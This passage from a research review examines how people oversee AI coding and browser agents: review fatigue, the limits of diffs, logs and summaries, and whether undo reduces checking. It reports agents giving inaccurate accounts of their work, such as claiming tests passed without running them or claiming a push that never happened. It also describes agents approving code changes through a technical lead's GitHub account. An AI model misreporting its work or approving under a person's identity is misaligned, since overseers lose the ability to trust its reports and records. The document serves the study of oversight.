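
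### Larger changes and the same number of comments

In the data of Bodkin and colleagues, the number of comments per thousand lines fell both because reviewers wrote less and because the changes got longer. Among reviewed changes without detectable AI use, the average length rose from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while comments fell from about 1.45 to 1.1 per change. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, compared with more than half for comments per line.

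Changes with detectable AI use were longer still in June 2026, averaging about 770 lines, but they also received about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem to have left roughly one comment per pull request regardless of its length, as we would expect if they set aside a certain amount of attention for each change rather than for each line.

These averages can mislead because Bodkin and colleagues counted every line in a change, including program-generated files that nobody was meant to read, and because a few enormous changes can pull the average up. Fewer comments may also mean that the code was cleaner or that an automated reviewer had already mentioned the obvious problems, so we can't tell from the record whether reviewers were satisfied or had stopped reading.

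Changes also got larger at the company with the productivity goal. The median pull request went from 35 lines to 61, and the share with 500 lines or more rose from 10% to 14%. Each developer changed about 2.4 times as many lines a month. The number of reviewers grew at about the same pace as the number of developers, so each reviewer also had about 2.4 times as many lines to review, a somewhat larger increase than the doubling in pull requests.

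The length of a change matters because reviewers have limited time. Someone with time to read 300 lines carefully will get through all of a 300-line change but only half of a 600-line one. If they read from the top until time runs out, they will miss any fault in the last file, however obvious. They could reach the end by reading twice as fast, but they might then miss faults throughout.

Agarwal and colleagues summarise code review research from before agents as showing that a change's size, its spread across files and the way a tool presents it all affect reviewers' workload and how well they detect defects. That research studied code written by people, who could usually explain it. An agent's change may be easier to read, because agents tend to write regular code with tidy descriptions, or harder, because no colleague knows the reasoning behind it.

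The repository studies don't show whether reviewers miss more faults in large changes, because they count reviews and comments rather than how many planted faults reviewers found. A controlled test would give reviewers the same fault in a short change and a long one, or in the first file and the last, and record how long they spent on each file. Without such a test on agent-written code, the falling number of comments per line is a reason to worry that reviewers are missing faults, but it doesn't measure how many they miss.

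### Reviewers who approve more as they go on

The clearest sign of something like approval fatigue in code review comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 repeat reviewers across 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they asked for changes less often, and they put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines.

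Smaller changes don't explain the rise in approval of agent pull requests, because the median pull request did not get smaller. The projects had not become more lenient in general either, since approval of human pull requests fell over the same period in the same repositories. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval still rose with a reviewer's experience after adjusting for the calendar date, which itself made almost no difference. Adjusting for the size of the change did not remove the effect either. The follow-up found a similar pattern among reviewers of two agents, Copilot and Devin.

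Only 65% of reviewers showed this pattern. Approving an agent's changes more readily over time is reasonable if the later changes are more likely to be sound. A reviewer who has seen fifty good changes from an agent has some evidence that it is reliable, and may also have learned to give it clearer tasks. These studies don't measure how many of the approved changes were faulty, so it's unclear whether approval rose because of justified trust or inattention.

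*Habituation at the Gate* also reports that reviews took 3.5 times as long from start to finish even as reviewers put less effort into comments. It suggests that changes waited longer in the queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting them. The paper calls this habituation under a growing workload, which combines two causes that need different remedies.

These findings can hold even though a growing share of agents' work received a human review in the sample of Agarwal and colleagues, who point out the apparent conflict. Projects could assign a human reviewer to more of the agents' changes while each reviewer, after months of such work, looks less closely. A rule that every change needs an approval would produce this combination.

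### Fatigue, lack of time or sensible triage

Cursory review could have at least three causes, and only the first is approval fatigue in a new place. Tired or habituated reviewers have time to read a change but don't read it properly, because so many earlier ones turned out fine. Overloaded reviewers would read it properly if they had more time. Other reviewers skip it on purpose, because they judge that the change is low-risk and that their attention is more useful elsewhere.

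At the company that He and colleagues studied, lack of time explains much of how closely people read changes. Each reviewer's pull requests doubled, but they still commented on about three a month, apparently because they had no time to review more carefully. AI-authored changes were as likely as comparable ones to get a human review, so reviewers were not losing interest in agents' work in particular. Careful review also became slower. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume took off, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays came back down mainly because fewer changes were carefully reviewed.

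Pressure to meet the target could have had the same effect. The company counted merged pull requests, and a reviewer who raises an objection delays a colleague's merge. He and colleagues can't separate the effect of this pressure from that of volume, because both grew together.

Reviewers' own accounts suggest that they triage deliberately. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Respondents were more willing to review a pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who answered questions and would maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, they tended to postpone it, pass it to someone else or turn it down, though they did not reject AI-written work on principle.

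This triage is sensible, but it leads reviewers to refuse or postpone weak submissions and doesn't show that the changes they approve without comment are safe. The survey also records what people say they do in described situations. Such answers can overstate how careful people are, as with the practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they read permission requests carefully.

Some people no longer routinely read code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing a way of working in which large numbers of agents run and people step in only by exception. A team that works like this has decided that other checks are enough, which is different from growing tired of reviewing. Whether the decision is sensible depends on how good those checks are.

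Triage fits less well with the changes the company merged. Changes of ten lines or fewer fell from 31% of pull requests to 22%, whereas one would expect the extra pull requests to be mostly trivial if reviewers had been letting only trivial work through. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 2.1 times as many new features, but 1.9 times as many maintenance changes such as dependency updates and tests. If anything, the share of work that looked safe to skip shrank, while the share that people commented on nearly halved.

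Triage also requires reviewers to recognise a risky change before reading it. They can do that for a change to the login system, but they will tend to skip a routine-looking database command that leaves out one condition, like the command that put 600 former customers back on the online shop's list.

The three causes predict different things, and a team could check them by planting known faults in a safe copy of its own work.

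| Observation | Fatigue | Lack of time | Sensible triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers handle many agent changes, but their queue stays short | They find fewer faults as the number grows | They find as many as before | They find as many as before in risky code |
| The team adds reviewers, so that each has a shorter queue | Experienced reviewers improve little | Reviewers find more faults | Little changes in risky code |
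| Reviewers take a break from agents' work and return to the same queue | They find more faults for a while | They still miss faults | Little changes |
| Somebody later examines the changes that received no comment | Serious faults turn up in all kinds of code | Serious faults turn up wherever time ran out | Faults are few and minor |

Several causes of poor review will overlap in real teams. A long queue tires reviewers, who then choose less carefully which changes to skip. Automated review leaves fewer faults to find, which makes the remaining ones easier to miss, even for reviewers who are rested and have time. A test therefore has to vary queue length, the reviewer's recent workload and the frequency of faults separately.

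An easier check would use records that teams already have. He and colleagues sorted the company's pull requests into new features, bug fixes and maintenance, and they know which ones received a written comment. If comments disappeared mainly from dependency updates but continued on features, that would suggest reviewers were triaging. If comments disappeared equally from all three types, reviewers were probably short of time or attention, and comparing the same reviewer's busy and quiet weeks would help to show which.

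## Do diffs, logs and summaries show what the agent did?

Much of an agent's work never becomes code, so figures on how closely people read pull requests don't cover it. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, an agent typically took 59 actions. These included editing files, searching, reading, running commands and fetching web pages. The diff, the log and the agent's summary each show a different part of this work.

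### Diffs and the actions behind them

A diff accurately shows which text changed, even if the agent is dishonest, but it omits any action that leaves the files unchanged. If the shop's agent had opened a file of passwords or sent part of the customer list to an outside service, the diff of the billing code would look the same. The diff also omits tests that failed along the way and edits that the agent made and then reversed.

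Reviewers who read diffs carefully therefore also need some way to check the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey that asked the same developers about both. The researchers recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and discarded the rest as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. The respondents came from 25 countries, though most lived in the United States, and about half used agents every day. The researchers wanted a range of practices and did not claim that the sample represents all developers.

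About half of the respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents generate. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so we can infer little about how developers handle an agent's actions from how carefully they read its code.

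An agent can send data out of a company without changing the company's code by combining two of the seven types of action listed in the survey. The first is reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% of respondents often approved without close review. The second is accessing the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review.

The 61% may sound worse than it is. A developer counts towards it by being lax about just one of seven types of action, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk request without checking it closely. The answers are also self-reported, so respondents may have misremembered the past month or overstated how carefully they read code. The survey had no question about whether they had approved some actions in advance through standing rules.

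*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed developers and found that those who inspect diffs were less likely than others to approve four types of action without close review, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. The paper suggests that a diff gives them something concrete to check, but the same people may simply be careful both when reviewing changes and when approving actions. Most of the other review practices in the survey were not clearly related to how people approved actions.

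Developers who skip a prompt could still look at the agent's actions later, but only 41 of the 203 respondents (20%) said they log or audit them, compared with 56% who inspect diffs. Yet in about a third of the answers on what would earn agents more autonomy, respondents asked for a clearer view of what agents do and why. According to the survey paper, developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also sometimes relied on the final output and paid limited attention to action logs. Most of those 17 developers worked for one technology company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review. A longer task leaves more room for actions that don't show up in the result.

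### What a log leaves unexplained

A log can show much of what a diff leaves out, such as which files the agent read and what it sent. But few people want to read one from start to finish. Many practitioners skim or skip the reasoning an agent displays as it works, and one told Salerno and colleagues that following it too closely makes the user "more of a maintainer of AI". A log of finished work is no shorter, and most of its entries are routine.

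Even someone who reads every entry may not learn why the agent took an action. The shop's log would not show whether the agent overlooked the cancelled accounts or concluded from an old file that they belonged on the list. If the system also stores the messages the agent wrote between actions, these may give a reason, but then the reviewer is relying on the agent's own account.

Logs can also leave out who authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or a record of the agent's actions, and another 23 partly did. Such a record can confirm that an agent called an outside service without showing who allowed the call, whether anyone checked the result, or what happens if someone disputes it.

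A case at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps lenders analyse borrowers, shows how this can undermine a review rule. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data and controls changes to its systems. Its evidence was a rule that every change to the main version of its software needed a passing automated test and an approval from an account other than the author's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the company's technical lead, describes what happened once agents worked under that rule.

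Between 3 and 16 October, 263 changes entered the main version, not counting routine updates by bots. All had the required test and approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried signs that an agent had written it, although the record showed one person checking another's work.

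Manji could identify these approvals because the software, which deletes agents' session transcripts after about 30 days, had not yet deleted these ones. The transcripts show that an agent issued the command to approve, but not who made the decision. Sometimes Manji had decided and the agent only passed the decision on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, so neither an auditor nor Manji can now establish which of the 71 changes, if any, a person judged carefully.

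The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, but they may not be purely human either. One engineer reported that agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides. No transcripts from the engineers' computers were available to confirm how often this happened. Outside these 263 merges, some changes went through without a valid approval or a completed test.

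An approval record can also omit the reviewer's conditions. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

The study covers one company with three engineers, and its author directed the agents, so the 27% is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But the same uncertainty can arise wherever agents work through people's accounts. It also affects counts of human review, such as those by He and colleagues, because excluding known bots does not exclude an agent that approves through a coworker's account. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and having people record their decisions through a channel that no agent can use.

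### The agent's account of its own work

Many users first read the message in which the agent sums up its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such messages with action logs from 5,851 coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. They matched each claim in a message to at most one action in the log and calculated the share of actions left out:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log).

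The average was 0.906, so a message referred to about one action in eleven. Messages were almost as complete for sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code as for other sessions.

This figure is low mostly because the messages are short. A typical message made four claims about a session of 59 actions. Each claim could match only one action, so even a good message of that length could cover at most 7% of the log (4 ÷ 59). A good summary also doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. In a second test, a language model that saw only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, and that score is also low largely because the messages are short.

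It matters more whether the message leaves out something the reader needed to know. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices an agent made without telling the user. The agent might have departed from its instructions or made an assumption where they were incomplete. The shop's agent made such a choice when it treated former customers as customers on the basic plan.

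Some messages also contain claims that the log doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They chose the 99 to cover the different verdicts of an automated grader, so the sample doesn't show how often agents make unsupported claims. In one case, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another agent said it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such action. In the survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

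The messages also tended to follow the agent's plan even when its actions had not. Agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had announced. An agent's message usually matched the log when the agent kept to its plan, but the further the agent departed from the plan, the more the order of events in its message resembled the plan instead. A reader who remembers the plan may therefore take the summary as confirmation that the agent followed it, even when it didn't. The mismatch doesn't prove that the results were wrong or that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

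A pull request comes with another kind of summary, the description at the top, which researchers can compare directly with the diff. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, did so for 24,014 merged pull requests from agents and 5,081 from people. They used language models trained on code to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers, *d* and *c*, and measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction:

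similarity = (*d* · *c*) ÷ (‖*d*‖ ‖*c*‖).

A score of 1 means the directions are identical. With one model, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 and people's averaged 0.93. With another, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78. By this measure, agents describe their changes at least as consistently as people do.

But a description can be similar to a diff and still be incomplete. If a change rewrites 200 lines of billing code and switches off a fraud check in a single line, a description that covers only the billing code would still be very similar to the diff. Ogenrwot and Businge say that the scores don't measure code quality or how well a reviewer understands the change. They also don't report scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, which would show how far the score falls when a description is plainly wrong. Even a close match between description and diff can't reveal a file that the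 agent read or a message that it sent.

### Does it help to see how the agent got there?

A reviewer could also receive the agent's trajectory, which contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its actions and their results. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves code review. The reviewers were AI agents, so the results are better evidence of whether a trajectory contains useful information than of whether people would use it.

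Luo and colleagues had three coding agents each complete 113 programming tasks. A language model then compared the 339 solutions with reference solutions and wrote 882 comments that a good reviewer might make. To check this method, the researchers applied it to 100 ordinary pull requests, where it recovered about 81% of the comments that human reviewers had made. The reviewing agents could always inspect the diff and the rest of the code, and the researchers varied what other information the agents received.

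| What the reviewing agent also received | Expected comments it made | Expected comments on faults that made the task fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The full trajectory | 25.9% | Not reported |
| Only the messages from the user and the agent | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Questions drawn from the trajectory, with links to the evidence | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The full trajectory helped in four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and slightly lowered the score in the other two. Its length may partly explain the mixed results, since the reviewing agents opened only about 10% of the text. They did better with a selection from it. The largest gain was for faults that made a task fail, although only 51 comments were about such faults.

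In one case, an agent's trajectory helped a reviewing agent find a fault. The first agent was adding a feature to a library that converts raw data into structured objects, and it wrote in a message that the feature would still respect any conversion rules users had defined. The reviewing agent tested this assumption and found that the new code ignored those rules and produced a plausible but wrong result. Someone reading only the diff could have found the fault too, but would have had less reason to look for it.

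Reviewers with only the diff didn't receive the task description, whereas the trajectory began with the user's request. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user wanted, and a company could give reviewers the request without storing any trajectory. Luo and colleagues also measured how many of the expected comments reviewers made, which doesn't count false alarms. Even the best method missed more than two-thirds of the expected comments, including some that reviewers with only the diff made.

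### Checking an agent that works in a browser

An agent that orders food or compares prices on the web often leaves no diff. The user may have only its answer, a list of its steps and some screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a browser and describes each step as it goes.

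In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. In a food order, the agent's record listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the record.

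In the second study, people judged finished tasks using shorter displays. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of this gap. But participants' own explanations suggest that some who saw the flowchart accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, though an agent can take a reasonable approach and still carry out a step badly.

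For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the record, and compared it with the standard one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The detailed figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms. With the new display, they caught errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

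People reviewing an agent's work afterwards in this study caught just over half of the errors, a rate that most research on agents' work doesn't report. The conditions were favourable, because half of the answers were wrong, the participants knew that their job was to check them, and they had about five minutes for each. One participant remarked that in ordinary use it is easy to stop thinking. Someone who expects the agent to be right and has other work to do would probably catch fewer errors. The tasks asked the agent for information, so the result may not apply to noticing that an agent has changed a setting or sent a message.

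Records of steps also don't show what the agent failed to do. When participants in the first study asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, the agent often gave an incomplete list because it hadn't scrolled down to the relevant section. The record has no entry for a recipe the agent never saw. Participants told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they wanted to know which sources the agent hadn't consulted and what it had looked for but not found. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

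### Evidence that reviewers want

Code reviewers seem to know that the agent's records are not enough. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve them, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Test coverage counted for less, which makes sense if the agent may have written the tests too. Respondents gave higher priority to inspecting the tests, running the code themselves and checking how it fits the rest of the project.

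Reviewers also wanted to know who was responsible for the change. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29.3% to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. If they were still uncertain at the end, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers need both the claims made about a change and someone who can vouch for them.

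These answers describe what reviewers say they require, but other answers suggest they don't always insist on it. Half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that they sometimes approve agent code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Both engineers at Bashi AI said that their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. The other said that reading the diff alone added little. An employee at the shop could compare the number of paying customers before and after the update. The 600 extra customers would stand out at once, even if the diff, log and summary all looked fine.

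## Does the ability to undo lead people to delegate more and check less?

If the employee at the online shop notices the 600 extra customers in time, a backup can put the old list back. Someone who knows this in advance may treat the agent differently. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) raised this possibility for ordinary software in *Alas I am Undone*. Computers are useful because a small action can have a large effect, but this also means that one stray key press can wipe out a document. Undo makes this power tolerable, but they questioned the natural assumption that more undo always means less risk.

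An employee who can rely on undo might delegate more tasks of the same kind, delegate riskier tasks (such as changing the live database instead of a copy), or check each task less closely. Delegating more tasks leads to more mistakes but also more finished work. With riskier tasks, a single mistake can do more damage. Checking less makes undo less useful, because people can only reverse the mistakes they notice.

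Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a safety measure, while moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear some of the consequences. An employee who is less careful because she can restore the backup in ten minutes is compensating for a lower risk, and she may be right to. It is moral hazard if she is less careful because the IT department will have to spend the weekend on the repair.

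### The argument about car safety

The best-known case of risk compensation comes from Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which studied American rules requiring safer cars. A safer car makes an accident less harmful to the driver, who therefore has less reason to drive carefully. Peltzman found evidence of somewhat more risk-taking after the rules came in. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson noted that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures, and that several other researchers had found that seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths.

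Later work also found some offsetting behaviour, but it mattered less. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984), the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites findings that drivers with anti-lock brakes follow other cars more closely, and that a mandatory head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race rose. Undo might similarly lead to more mistakes but fewer disasters in agents' work.

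*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found risk compensation in some settings and not in others, depending on whether people could see the safety measure, whether they believed it worked, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they had. An agent's undo button could easily meet all four conditions, because the user can see it, expects it to work, saves time by checking less and is free to do so.

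Crandall and Graham's reassuring result about cars may not carry over to agents. A seat belt still protects a driver who speeds up or stops paying attention, but undo helps only if the user notices the mistake, so a user who stops checking effectively loses its protection.

Undo could also give people more reason to check an agent's work afterwards, because they can fix the mistakes they find. An employee who can't restore the database gains little from discovering what happened to it. But undo also makes care beforehand less valuable, because mistakes do less harm. So it might lead people to read fewer prompts but more results, as its supporters hope. Theory alone can't tell us whether the extra checking would make up for the reduced care.

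### When somebody else runs the rollback

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose services that void or undo an agent's actions on request, much as banks void fraudulent payments. They also warn that making such rollbacks readily available would create moral hazard, giving users less incentive to monitor their agents and developers less incentive to build good tools for overseeing them. Whoever runs the rollback service would bear the burden of the resulting failures.

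That operator might be a bank, a merchant or the administrator of a messaging system. Chan and colleagues expect some operators to resist rollbacks, since an online shop can't easily predict demand if customers' agents keep reversing their orders. Somebody also has to examine each rollback request. Governments might have to require rollbacks in some cases, much as American law already lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges.

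Chan and colleagues suggest using insurance terms such as premiums, deductibles and co-payments to keep users careful. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks would each cause a loss of $2,000, and a check costing $10 of the user's time would prevent half of these losses. Without a rollback service, the check saves an average of $20 per task (0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000), so it is worth doing. But the user saves nothing by checking if a free service reverses everything.

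A deductible, the part of each loss that the user still pays, would have to exceed $1,000 in this example to make the $10 check worthwhile again (0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10). A co-payment, a fixed percentage of each loss, would have to exceed 50%. A flat premium would not help, because careful and careless users would pay the same, but a premium that rose after each claim might.

Under terms this strict, a user who has to pay $1,000 to reverse a $500 mistake may leave it in place, which is unfair if the mistake harms somebody else. Such terms also work poorly inside a company, because the employee decides how carefully to check but the employer pays the deductible. Chan and colleagues leave open whether access to rollbacks could instead depend on how reliable the agent is.

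In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) are more worried about developers. Developers decide how confident an agent must be that an action matches the user's wishes before it acts without asking. Frequent questions tire users out, so when actions are easy to undo, developers may lower the required confidence and let the agent guess more often. Approval fatigue would then become a reason to weaken the checks before an action and rely on rollback to undo wrong guesses.

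Bhatia and Neuman propose a lasting penalty to an agent's reputation each time its actions make a rollback necessary, even if the rollback restores everything, much as aviation programmes record near misses. The penalty would need to account for how many tasks the agent had done, or the busiest agents would look the worst. It might also tempt developers to make undo harder to use. Bhatia and Neuman describe the moral hazard as a hypothesis they have not measured, and note that risk compensation remains disputed even in safety engineering.

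### What developers report and what usage data show

Developers who give agents more autonomy don't seem to compensate by being more careful. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Pairing these activities with the seven types of action gives 77 comparisons. In 48 of them, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, with weak to moderate correlations (0.16 to 0.43). Another 110 comparisons, between autonomy and the use of safeguards, showed no statistically significant link.

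The pattern was strongest for planning, architecture, and security and compliance, where it may be least desirable. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in any of these areas were more likely to approve all seven types of action without close review. Autonomy in documentation and research showed no such link. The 48 results all come from the same developers, so they are not independent. Autonomy also varied far more between developers than between activities (27.6% of the variation compared with 2.1%), so a generally relaxed attitude in some developers could account for many of the correlations.

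Of the 175 usable answers on what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, 34 (19%) mentioned being able to limit or undo the damage from mistakes. Requests for reliability (66%), a clearer view of the agent's actions and limits on what it may do (34%) were all more common. The 19% also includes people who wanted sandboxes, which contain damage rather than reverse it. So a fair number of developers say they would delegate more if they could undo more, but their answers don't show whether they would also check less. The survey paper recommends that agents offer checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects "instead of catching every problem before approval".

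Anthropic's usage data show people handing over more control. In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of that increase must come from removing the prompts, since each prompt was an interruption, so it doesn't mean that users hand over tasks nine times as large.

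Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the period before the default changed. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, so this growth applies to a small minority of uses.

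Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This may mean that they watch it closely, as Anthropic suggests, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. How often users interrupt therefore doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes they catch.

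None of these figures isolates the effect of undo. Claude Code saves checkpoints for newcomers and experienced users alike, so undo can't easily explain the difference between them. Experienced users have had time to learn which tasks the agent does well, and people who stay long enough to become experienced may have been more trusting to begin with. The longer runs since August followed the introduction of an automated check, which gives users another reason to check less themselves. In the survey, delegating a lot may lead developers to care more about undo, rather than the reverse.

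There is also little natural variation in reversibility to study. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those actions, such as emailing a customer, differ from the rest in many ways besides reversibility.

### How much extra delegation undo can support

A simple calculation shows when changes in behaviour would cancel the benefit of undo. Suppose that without undo every harmful change causes its full loss. With undo, the user catches and reverses a share *c* of harmful changes, each at a tenth of the full loss. The loss per task, as a share of what it was before, is

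(1 − *c*) + 0.1*c* = 1 − 0.9*c*.

If *c* is 60%, missed changes contribute 40% of the original loss and reversed ones 6%, for a total of 46%. The user could then delegate about 2.2 times as many tasks (1 ÷ 0.46) before the total loss returned to its old level. This margin shrinks quickly as the detection rate falls.

| Harmful changes caught and reversed | Loss per task compared with no undo | Growth in delegation that cancels the gain |
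|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 40% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 82% | 1.2 times |

A user who delegates twice as many tasks must catch and reverse at least 56% of harmful changes to avoid losing more than before. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a browser agent, participants who knew their job was to check caught 54% of wrong answers. If the user delegates only a quarter more tasks, they need to catch and reverse about 22% of harmful changes.

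The three effects also multiply one another. Suppose a user delegates 1.5 times as many tasks, each task carries 1.4 times the risk, and the share of errors caught and reversed falls from 60% to 40%. If a reversed error still causes 10% of its original loss, any one of these changes alone would leave the total loss at no more than 69% of its level without undo. All three together would raise it to 134% (1.5 × 1.4 × 0.64).

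The calculation favors undo because it assumes that nobody stopped any harmful changes before. If undo replaces prompts at which people refused 13.6% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did, the earlier loss was only 86.4% of the assumed amount, and the margin shrinks from 2.2 to 1.9 times. A higher total loss can still be worth accepting, because each extra task also produces something useful. A company that delegates three times as much and loses a little more than before may be much better off, as long as the people who bear the losses also get the benefits.

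### Experiments on actions people can take back

No published experiment appears to have given undo to only some users of an AI agent and compared how much each group delegated and how well it checked. The nearest study of agents, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), compared different tasks rather than access to undo. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

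This fits the idea that people hand over reversible work more freely, but the evidence is weak. The email was also the only action that another person would see. Pochampally and colleagues also classed checking which file to submit for a grade as irreversible, yet that task received the lowest rating. The agent only identified the file, so the student could still look at it before submitting. The students' wish to check results by hand did not differ reliably between tasks, so there is no sign that reversibility made them less careful afterwards, although 20 people are too few to rule that out. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others separately.

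*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate fully, verify its work or do without it. In 79% of the trials with high trust, they still chose to verify its work or do without it. The trials did not vary whether people could undo the system's work, but they suggest that a user who feels safer may keep checking.

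Studies of other kinds of software test this question more directly. *Just Undo It* (2024) compared several undo techniques for people building things together in virtual reality. Participants used undo whenever they had it and felt more successful, but they did not necessarily succeed more. Some said they were not afraid to make mistakes and were willing to take risks. A designer may want that in a building exercise, where a failed attempt does little harm.

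Shopping has less in common with using agents, but it bears more directly on the question because a return policy is a form of undo. Wood (2001), in *Remote purchase environments*, studied how lenient return policies affect people who buy products without seeing them first. The University of Florida's *UF Study* (1998), an account of the same line of research, describes surveys of 120 students and further experiments in which people ordered real products from a catalogue. With a lenient policy, they were more likely to order and spent less time deciding. Wood also found that they did not deliberate longer once they had the product. If users of agents behave in the same way, they will delegate more readily without spending longer on review afterwards. Unlike a shopper who knowingly keeps a disappointing jumper, however, a user may never learn that an agent's change was faulty.

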